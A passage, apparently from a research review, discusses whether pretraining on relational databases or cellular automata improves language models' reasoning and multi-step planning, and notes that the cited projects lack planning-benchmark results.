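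Pretraining on structured data itself may be more useful for such tasks. *Large-Scale Pretraining unlocks Few-Shot Prediction for Relational Data* describes a model that was trained on 650 real databases and makes accurate predictions on new tasks from only hundreds of labelled examples. Relational databases link their tables, so they are closer to knowledge graphs than single tables. But the model is a specialised predictor, so its success doesn't show that training on databases would improve a language model's reasoning.

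### Multi-step tasks without planning

None of these projects reports results on a planning benchmark. Sorting a list or adding long numbers takes several steps, but the procedure is fixed, so the network never has to choose between courses of action. The closest result comes from earlier work, mentioned by Shinnick and colleagues, in which training on cellular automata modestly improved the prediction of chess moves. Finding a good move may require looking ahead, but a model can also predict moves by imitating common patterns.

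Predicting how a cellular automaton's state will change is a skill that planners also need, but cellular automata have no actions to choose and no goal to reach.
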